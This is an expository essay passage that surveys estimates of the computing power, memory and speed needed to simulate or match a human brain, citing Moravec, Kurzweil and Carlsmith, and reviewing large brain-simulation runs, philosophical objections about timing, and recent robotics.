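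Rapaport's case against impossibility is persuasive, but he has less to offer on feasibility. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) argues that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed, but it expressly leaves aside physical limitations, which could also be permanent obstacles. Landgrebe and Smith now write that simulability in principle is compatible with their view that the models are unobtainable in practice. Given that concession, much of the dispute about brain simulation is about how good a partial model has to be and which details of a neuron affect the rest of the brain.

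## How much computation a human brain would require

The amount of computation a silicon brain would need depends on how much of a real brain's detail it has to include, and neuroscientists disagree about that. Published estimates range from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second. The highest is for tracking single molecules, which few people think is necessary, but even the estimates seriously proposed for thinking differ by a factor of about a billion.

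*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the broadest survey of these estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. That is easier to estimate than the minimum. Similarly, an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, though a better engineer might use far fewer.

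### Scaling up from the retina

One method is to find a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and multiply. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output, each reporting edges or motion in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

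10<sup>6</sup> fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

Both steps can be challenged. Size is only one basis for scaling up, and Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. Carlsmith finds that scaling by neurons can give as little as 10<sup>12</sup> and scaling by synapses as much as 10<sup>15</sup>.

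The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash does not occur, and adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Two newer artificial neural networks, built to predict the firing of retinal cells, use about 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per output cell, compared with Moravec's estimate of 1,000. Scaling them up to the brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. But predicting a cell's exact firing pattern is a different task from detecting edges, and nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

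Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex, comparing it with an image classifier that needs 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. His estimates ranged from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, depending on how much of the cortex he assumed was classifying images and how much he thought the classifier had to improve. He puts little weight on the result because the classifier and the cortex may be too different for the comparison to make sense.

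### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method ignores what the brain is doing and counts events. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses. Each synapse may then raise or lower the voltage of the next cell, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. The simplest model treats this as one addition. The total is then

neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike at a synapse.

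With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 1,000 synapses each, one spike per second and one operation per event, the answer is 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, the same as Moravec's. The agreement is partly luck, as the ranges that Carlsmith uses make clear:

| Factor | Low | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | Very small |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
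| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10,000 times |

Only the first factor is well known. One careful count found 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

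Changes in the assumed firing rate have altered estimates the most. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed an average of about that rate. But spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may show higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Replacing 100 spikes per second with a rate between 0.1 and 1 lowers the estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

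The number of operations per event depends on what a synapse contributes. Accounting for its strength takes one addition. Its effect on the next cell also rises and fades over milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for this, plus at least 10 for learning. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 leaves some room for processes that researchers don't yet fully understand.

Another assumption behind the table is that a synapse requires no computation until a spike reaches it. A program that instead updates every synapse every millisecond performs 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, even at one operation per update, and nearly all of them are for inactive synapses.

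The model must also repeatedly calculate whether each neuron fires, though there are far fewer neurons than synapses. A simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a cell's membrane, takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this is more than necessary.

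### Kurzweil's figures

In 2005, Kurzweil used both methods. A model of the brain regions that locate sounds needed about 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second to do the work of roughly a thousandth of the brain, which implies 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, needed 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which implies 10<sup>15</sup> for the whole brain. To be cautious, he adopted 10<sup>16</sup> for functional equivalence, meaning a machine that does what a brain does, even if it works differently inside.

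Uploading a particular person would take more computation, because it would require modeling that person's own synapses. Kurzweil assumed 10<sup>14</sup> connections, each able to act about 200 times a second, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> events per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event for the complicated ways a neuron's inputs interact, and arrived at 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second.

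In his 2024 book, he lowered the figure for functional equivalence to about 10<sup>14</sup>. His 2005 count of synaptic events gives the same number if each connection acts once per second instead of 200 times. A factor of 100 has a limited effect on his forecasts because computing power per dollar has grown that much in well under two decades.

### How much detail, and how likely

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the cost of simulating the same brain at different levels of detail. Their figures include these:

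| What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| The chemistry of each cell | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The states of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between neural spikes and cell chemistry. People who attend such workshops are not a neutral sample, and the range is wide. Simulating cell chemistry takes ten million times as much computation as simulating spikes.

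Carlsmith went further and attached probabilities to his ranges. They apply to a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as the original:

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>13</sup> | about 15% |
| 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | about 30% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | about 30% |
| 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | about 20% |
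| Above 10<sup>21</sup> | about 5% |

Carlsmith's median estimate is around 10<sup>15</sup>. If the machine need not copy the brain's layout, he thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and he puts the chance that it needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he says that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. Someone who accepts his estimates should expect hardware to stop being the main obstacle at roughly the level a single chip has now reached.

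### The case for much higher figures

The simple count treats a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is large enough. But a real neuron's inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, the dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Spikes use energy, so the dendritic spikes probably have a function.

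In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, a figure that tried to include the computing that dendrites and other cellular machinery might do. This was nearly two million times his estimate of what the fastest computer of July 2013 could do in practice.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested the complexity of a single cell more directly. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of neuron from the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. In the 2020 version of their work, a good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The version published in 2021 gives five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most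 of the difficulty came from those receptors.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network requires. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, the first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-add operations, and the other six layers together perform about 3.4 million. The total is roughly 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. The simple count gives 1,000 FLOP/s for a neuron with 1,000 synapses, so the network-based estimate is about 20 million times higher.

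This is the best experimental evidence for a very high figure, but it is an upper bound. The researchers thought a smaller network might do as well. They also required very precise predictions, and the brain may not depend on that precision. They proposed a good test of their view, teaching a single real neuron to do something that needs such a network, like recognizing handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

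Dario Amodei, another adviser to the project, offered a general reason to think that dendrites add little computation. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs at one operation each and then applies a curve to the total, which takes 10 more operations, for a total of 1,010. Now give it ten dendritic branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and applies its own curve before passing the result to the cell body. The total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these extra steps than there are inputs, which limits the increase to about 11 times. However, this limit assumes that both models process every input at every time step. If a model processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to update each dendritic branch every millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the computation it needs by roughly 100 or 1,000.

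### Imitating a part and doing its job

Many of the high figures are estimates of the computation needed to imitate a neuron, which may be far more than is needed to do what the neuron does for the brain. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors switching up to 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per clock tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

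Some evidence suggests that brains can also be simplified. In the stomach of crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons produce a rhythm that drives its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a small model of that circuit and found that very different cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. In larger networks, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions, which suggests considerable duplication. Moravec's estimate relies on this kind of simplification. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one, because he was estimating the needs of efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons.

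However, nobody could work out the chip's true speed from its transistor count without knowing how the chip works, and nobody knows how most of the brain works. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, points out that most models of it fail to capture its smooth changes from one mode of operation to another. A model that uses little computation might therefore leave out something essential. Experts disagree largely about the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that any detail can safely be left out. The forecasters who followed I. J. Good mostly belong to the first group. The chip example is a good reason to doubt that thinking requires 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, but it doesn't establish that 10<sup>14</sup> is enough.

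### Myers and Kurzweil on the genome

Kurzweil has also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because the instructions for growing one fit in the human genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, about half of which describe the brain. He compared those 25 million bytes to a million lines of code.

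The biologist PZ Myers objected in a 2010 blog post, "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain", that the genome is not a program for a brain. It specifies proteins and helps control when cells make them, but a brain forms only as those proteins and cells interact with one another and their surroundings throughout development. Deriving a brain from the genome sequence would mean working out all of those interactions.

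Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome. He used the genome's size as a limit on how much information the brain's initial design contains, and expected researchers to learn the design by studying brains. He also said he had predicted success within two decades, not within one as the press had reported.

Kurzweil has a case that the genome limits the length of the brain's design. Moravec had similarly observed that a few billion bits of genome can't specify 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. But Myers was right that a short description can be extremely hard to use, and a limit on the length of the design doesn't limit how many operations per second the finished brain performs. A program of a few lines can run for years on a supercomputer. The genome also doesn't contain what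 a person has learned. At one byte per synapse, an adult brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses hold four million times as much as Kurzweil's 25 million bytes.

### Memory and the movement of data

A FLOP/s figure counts only arithmetic, not storing data or moving it to the processor. A brain model has to store the strength of every synapse and fetch it whenever a spike arrives there, and both could be harder than the arithmetic.

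Moravec allowed one byte per synapse and put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes. The higher synapse count of 10<sup>15</sup> would raise that to 1,000 terabytes. One byte is fairly generous for a synapse's strength alone, since measurements and theory mostly suggest between a fraction of a bit and about five bits. But a model must also record which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits. One estimate that Carlsmith cites allows 16 bytes per synapse for everything, which raises the total to between 1,600 and 16,000 terabytes. Izhikevich had too little memory to store the connections in his large simulation, so the program regenerated them at every time step.

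Nvidia's B200, an accelerator chip in wide use in 2026, has about 190 gigabytes of fast memory and performs up to about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations per second. By the simple synapse count, one chip is more than fast enough to match a brain, but holding even 100 terabytes would take over 500 chips. Together, those chips can perform more than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, about 2,000 times Carlsmith's median.

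The computer also has to move data fast enough. If 10<sup>14</sup> spikes reach synapses every second and the computer reads one byte for each, it has to read 100 terabytes per second. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so this would take 13 chips, although the additions would use only about 2% of one chip's arithmetic capacity. The 500 chips needed for storage can easily read that much between them, but they also have to exchange spikes, because a neuron stored on one chip will have synapses on many others. The brain avoids most of this data movement by keeping each synapse's strength at the synapse. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends only about a billion bytes per second over long distances.

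AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's computation from its internal communication. It treated the brain as a network in which spikes cross between 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> links per second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link per second they could cross in a standard test. The same ratio would give the brain 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that brains have the same balance between computing and communication as supercomputers.

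### Which estimates hardware has already met

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a $10,000 chip could reach 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer could reach 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The B200 is about 45 times faster than that chip, although part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers. Carlsmith guesses that eight bits are precise enough for synapses, so the lower precision is acceptable here. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reaches about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s at the much higher precision that physicists need, and has over 5,000 terabytes of memory. The largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

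| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Kurzweil in 2024 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 |
| Carlsmith's median | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Kurzweil in 2005, functional equivalence | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 |
| Top of the synapse count | 10<sup>17</sup> | 23 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 220 |
| Kurzweil in 2005, uploading | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2,200 |
| Dettmers | 10<sup>21</sup> | 220,000 |
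| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 440,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 billion |

A single chip therefore meets the lowest estimates, and El Capitan meets every estimate up to 10<sup>18</sup>. The largest data centres are close to Dettmers's figure or past it, at least in theory. Simulating cell chemistry would take far more computation than any of these machines can provide. Programs rarely run at a chip's peak speed, and a brain model that spends most of its time fetching synapses would run well below it, so the number of chips needed would be higher than each row shows.

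For anyone who accepts the lower or middle estimates, a lack of raw computing power is no longer a reason to doubt premise 3, as it was when Vinge worried that the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. But the estimates assume that the right software already exists, and they cover only the computation needed to run it. Training a system can take far more. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10<sup>19</sup>.

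## Speed, timing and real-time thinking

A computer can have enough FLOP/s to match a brain and still respond too late to be useful. Critics of the singularitarian argument have raised several objections about time, which are easy to confuse. One is that a mind that runs too slowly can't act in the world. Another is that the exact timing of neural events carries information that simple models of neurons leave out. A third is that computation is the wrong kind of process, because a program fixes the order of its steps but not how long they take. Of these, only the first is a serious problem for a silicon brain.

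### Can a mind be too slow?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett believed that the right program could give a machine a mind, but he suspected that only a brain could run it fast enough. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he discusses a story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world, and a sceptic's objection that such beings couldn't have brains because not even five cells on a flat surface can all be connected to one another without wires crossing. Dennett replies that the signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. Given unlimited time, a flat brain could then do anything a three-dimensional one can. But its signals would spend much of their time waiting, and he writes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in any practical sense.

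How fast we need to think depends on how fast events happen. If everything important to us happened a hundred times more slowly, we could think a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing. Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. Dennett says we might therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

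Dennett then argues that a silicon brain might always be slower than an organic one. Suppose each neuron uses the molecules inside it to compute when to fire. A chip that simulates those molecules has to use parts much larger than they are, so it might run slower than a real neuron, even though signals travel far faster in electronics than in nerves. Dennett calls this speculative. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron can't exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread and grow too slowly to change a spike in time. Still, Dennett thinks it foolish to bet against the possibility. If he ever saw something moving about with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, he would wager that an organic brain was controlling it.

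Part of this case is out of date. Dennett cited an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day. A single AI chip now exceeds that figure, so his conclusion now depends on his point about molecules. *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a newer version of the worry, using ATP as its main example. ATP supplies cells with energy, but it also carries signals between brain cells, and outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking. The post concludes that simulating every such influence may be too demanding for any computer on Earth. One commenter replied that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error.

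The influence of molecules on spikes supports Dennett only if the molecules' fast, detailed movements matter to thought. Adenosine, for example, seems to be a main cause of sleepiness, but sleepiness builds up over hours, and a program can update a slowly changing quantity with very little computation.

Many people have the opposite intuition, that a slowed mind is still a mind. Under relativity, an astronaut travelling close enough to the speed of light thinks a thousand times more slowly by clocks on Earth, but nobody would conclude that she has no mind. Dennett can accept this example, since events on the ship slow down with her. His claim about the slow twin is harder to accept if having a mind means having experiences. John Searle, the philosopher Dennett was attacking, objected in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that Dennett presupposes "a kind of behaviorism", the view that anything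 that behaves as if it had mental states must have them. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to think that a mind disappears when it becomes too slow to steer a body.

If thinking means performing tasks, the two sides disagree about less than it seems, because only some tasks have deadlines. A silicon brain that ran 1,000 times slower than a human brain could still prove theorems. But in conversation, the silicon brain would need 33 minutes for a reply that takes a person two seconds, and it could never catch a ball. Dennett's argument therefore clarifies premise 3, by defining "useful speed" relative to the task, and doesn't challenge premise 2.

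### The timing of spikes

On the FUTURES Podcast, Lee objects that treating neurons as logic functions ignores when they fire, which neuroscientists know to be extremely important. He traces the idea that neurons compute logic functions to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in the 1940s. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers later concluded that copying those functions in another material would copy the mind. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, time passes in ticks, and a neuron fires at each tick if enough of its inputs fired at the previous one. Two spikes that arrive at different moments within a tick therefore have the same effect as two that arrive together.

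The evidence supports Lee here. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and people can detect a difference of around 10 microseconds between their ears. In *First Spikes in Ensembles of Human Tactile Afferents* (2004), Roland Johansson and Ingvars Birznieks found that the relative timing of the first spikes from a fingertip carries information about an object's shape and the direction of a force. Timing also affects learning. In *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (1998), Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of connected rat neurons fire repeatedly and found that synapses grew stronger when the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker when it fired up to about 20 milliseconds after.

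Not every part of the brain relies on such precision. Michael London and colleagues estimated in *Sensitivity to Perturbations in Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (2010) that one extra spike in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the cells it connects to. Because small disturbances multiply this quickly, they concluded that this part of the cortex probably relies mainly on how often cells fire.

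A computer model can store the time of each spike as a number, just as it stores a voltage. If the model advances in fixed steps, the programmer can shorten them, but this requires proportionally more computation. Steps of 10 microseconds require ten times as many updates as steps of 100 microseconds. Other simulators calculate only when a spike arrives and can record its time as precisely as the user likes.

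Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, describe a simulator that can do some of its work out of order and still produce the correct spike times. Each spike carries the time step at which it occurred, and the program adds the synapse's delay to find the step at which it takes effect. Suppose a processor has reached step 50 when it receives a spike that should have taken effect at step 47. It restores the affected neuron's saved state from step 46, adds the spike and recalculates the later steps. If the neuron now stays silent at a step where it had previously fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the false signal.

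Lee is right about the logic-gate model, but his point doesn't apply to digital simulation in general. The computer's actual speed matters for spike timing only when the simulation must exchange signals with something outside it, such as a body or a living neuron.

### Is computation too detached from time?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a more radical objection in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example is the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. One could build a computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and then starts again. Watt's governor has none of these stages. It has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the valve, and as the engine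 slows they drop and open it. The angle of the arms, θ, changes according to

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r represents friction. The arms affect the engine and the engine affects the arms, continuously and at the same time.

Van Gelder suggests that brains, bodies and surroundings may be coupled in the same way. The governor's equation includes time as a measurable quantity, but the definition of a Turing machine gives its steps only an order, so each step could take a microsecond or a century. He thinks a theory of cognition without durations leaves out something essential, since seeing, speaking and walking all depend on when things happen.

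Van Gelder's proposal may be right about how to explain thinking, but it gives no reason to doubt that a computer could do the governor's job. An engineer can replace the continuous equation with one that advances in steps and compute the arm angle at the end of each. If the steps are short compared with the time the engine takes to change speed, the engine will run almost as it did before. Digital controllers already regulate car engines this way. The controller must finish each calculation before the next reading arrives, so van Gelder's objection amounts to a requirement that the computer be fast enough.

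Gershenson (2011), a computer scientist, argues in *Are Minds Computable?* that universal Turing machines can't compute minds because minds are interactive. A universal Turing machine starts with a program and all its data, takes no further input, and delivers its result only when it stops. A mind constantly receives new input and isn't trying to reach a final answer.

A program can handle this by treating each moment as a separate computation. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the system's state at step t and i<sub>t</sub> the input that arrives then. The program calculates

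s<sub>t+1</sub> = f(s<sub>t</sub>, i<sub>t</sub>),

sends an output that depends on the new state, and repeats. Each calculation of f finishes, but the loop can run for as long as the machine has power. Nobody can predict the outputs without knowing the inputs, but the same is true of any web server. Gershenson himself observes that ordinary computers already accept input while they run and need not halt, and he sees no hardware obstacle to modelling minds. He thinks the remaining difficulty is getting machines to cope with situations their designers didn't foresee, which is a problem about the choice of f.

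### How slowly brain simulations run

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a model of each cell's chemistry is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for each second of brain activity. On a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, the slowdown factor is

10<sup>25</sup> / 10<sup>18</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>.

One second of thought would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days, and one minute would take 19 years. The estimate for a model of spiking neurons is 10<sup>18</sup>, so the same computer should run that model in real time. In practice, spiking models of that size have run much more slowly.

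In 2013, researchers in Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on the K computer, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). The simulation took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of activity, making it 2,400 times slower than real time. The network was about 1% of the size of the brain's and had random connections, and the team wanted to test the technology. Markus Diesmann, who led the work, expected computers capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second to be able to simulate every neuron and synapse in a human brain.

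*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated 86 billion neurons, the full number in a human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. A straight line through those two figures suggests that the model would need nearly 50 seconds even if no neurons fired, so a lower firing rate would not bring it close to real time.

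A 2025 model of the mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer has far fewer neurons but represents each in more detail, as a tree of hundreds of connected compartments. It ran no more than 32 times slower than real time. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped build it, told GeekWire that models this detailed commonly run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest human-scale run so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on China's LineShine supercomputer. It reports that the main computation took nearly 49 minutes, but not how much brain activity was simulated.

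Some brain models already run in real time. Lu and colleagues list a simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons that took 0.78 seconds per second of activity. The cerebellum has a very regular structure. In *Real-time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020), Oliver Rhodes and colleagues ran a model of a square millimetre of cortex in real time on the SpiNNaker machine in Manchester. SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic computer, which means its circuits imitate the layout of a nervous system.

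| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Cat-sized cerebellum, 2019 | 1 billion | Not listed | Shoubu, 1,280 processors | 0.78 |
| Square millimetre of cortex, 2020 | 77,000 | 0.3 billion | SpiNNaker | 1 |
| Human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
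| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

These figures don't form a simple trend, because the models differ so much in detail. But they show that a human-scale model of simple neurons can run no more than about 100 times slower than real time. That is fast enough for many experiments but much too slow for raising a mind, since ten years of simulated childhood would take 650 years at a slowdown factor of 65.

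### Why adding processors stops helping

A large simulation divides the neurons among thousands of processors. Each calculates what its own neurons do, sends their spikes to the processors that hold the receiving cells, and waits for the spikes it needs before going on. The time per step is roughly

T = A/p + C,

where A is the time one processor would need for all the arithmetic, p is the number of processors and C is the time spent exchanging and sorting spikes. Adding processors shrinks the first term but leaves the second, and C can even grow as more processors have to communicate. A model with steps of 0.1 milliseconds must complete 10,000 steps a second to run in real time. If C averaged 1 millisecond per step, the slowdown factor could never fall below 10, no matter how many processors the owner bought.

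Supercomputer networks carry spikes inefficiently. The average message in the *CerebroSim* run was 357 bytes, but network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. A message that small uses only about 4% of a link's capacity. Each process also had to send spikes to around 19,000 others on average, and the set of firing neurons changes from step to step. Feng, Lyu and colleagues partly overcame these problems by bundling messages going the same way. They also used the delay before a real spike reaches its target to send messages while the processors did other work.

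Even so, communication delays eventually limited the speed. When they simulated half a brain, doubling the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the program only about 1.5 times as fast, because there was no longer enough arithmetic to fill the time spent communicating. The full-brain run sustained 24 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. If the earlier cell-chemistry model also ran at 1% of peak speed, one second of thought would take nearly 32 years instead of 116 days.

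Some of the delay occurs inside each processor. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) report in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* that, for simple neurons, the main obstacle to greater speed was delivering spikes after they had arrived at a node, rather than arithmetic or traffic between nodes. The program has to find each spike's target synapses, which are scattered through memory, and fetch their data to do only one or two additions. Neuromorphic machines reduce the problem by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it and by using networks built for very small messages. The obstacle is therefore partly a mismatch between brain models and general-purpose computers, and better designs could remove some of it.

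### What the simulations leave out

The human-scale models reproduce patterns of electrical activity, but none of them thinks. Their builders had to guess the detailed wiring. *CerebroSim* uses brain scans to estimate how strongly small regions connect, then draws the individual synapses at random. Lu and colleagues adjusted their model to fit one person's brain scans and reported a correlation above 0.65 between the model's activity and the real brain's during a visual task. This test compares average activity across regions, so a network could pass it without being able to recognize anything.

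*CerebroSim* also omits plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning, because biologists don't yet know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. Leaving it out makes the model much easier to run. Since the synapses never change, the program can discard them and regenerate them from a random-number formula whenever a spike arrives, which cut memory use to about a fifth in tests. Synapses changed by learning would have to stay in memory. The mouse model also lacks plasticity, along with neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave) and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov warned in GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be unfinished or wrong.

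Researchers have measured the wiring of much smaller brains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million measured synapses, and a model of a worm's nervous system that controls a simulated body and responds to what happens to it. This is the kind of interaction Gershenson asks for, but a simulated body can be paused while the brain model computes, so the model doesn't have to keep up with real time as it would with a real body.

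### Robots that act in real time

Robots provide a more direct test of whether digital computers can keep up with the world, since they don't need to imitate a brain. Lee took their slow progress as evidence that cognition consists in the interaction between a brain and its environment. When he gave his interview, robots folded towels very slowly and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and progress on self-driving cars seemed to have stalled. He thought interacting with the messy physical world would make machines less digital and less algorithmic.

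Robots have since improved while their controllers have remained digital. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. It completed them 20% to 30% faster than an earlier baseline, with success rates 30% to 100% higher, depending on the type of task. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate.

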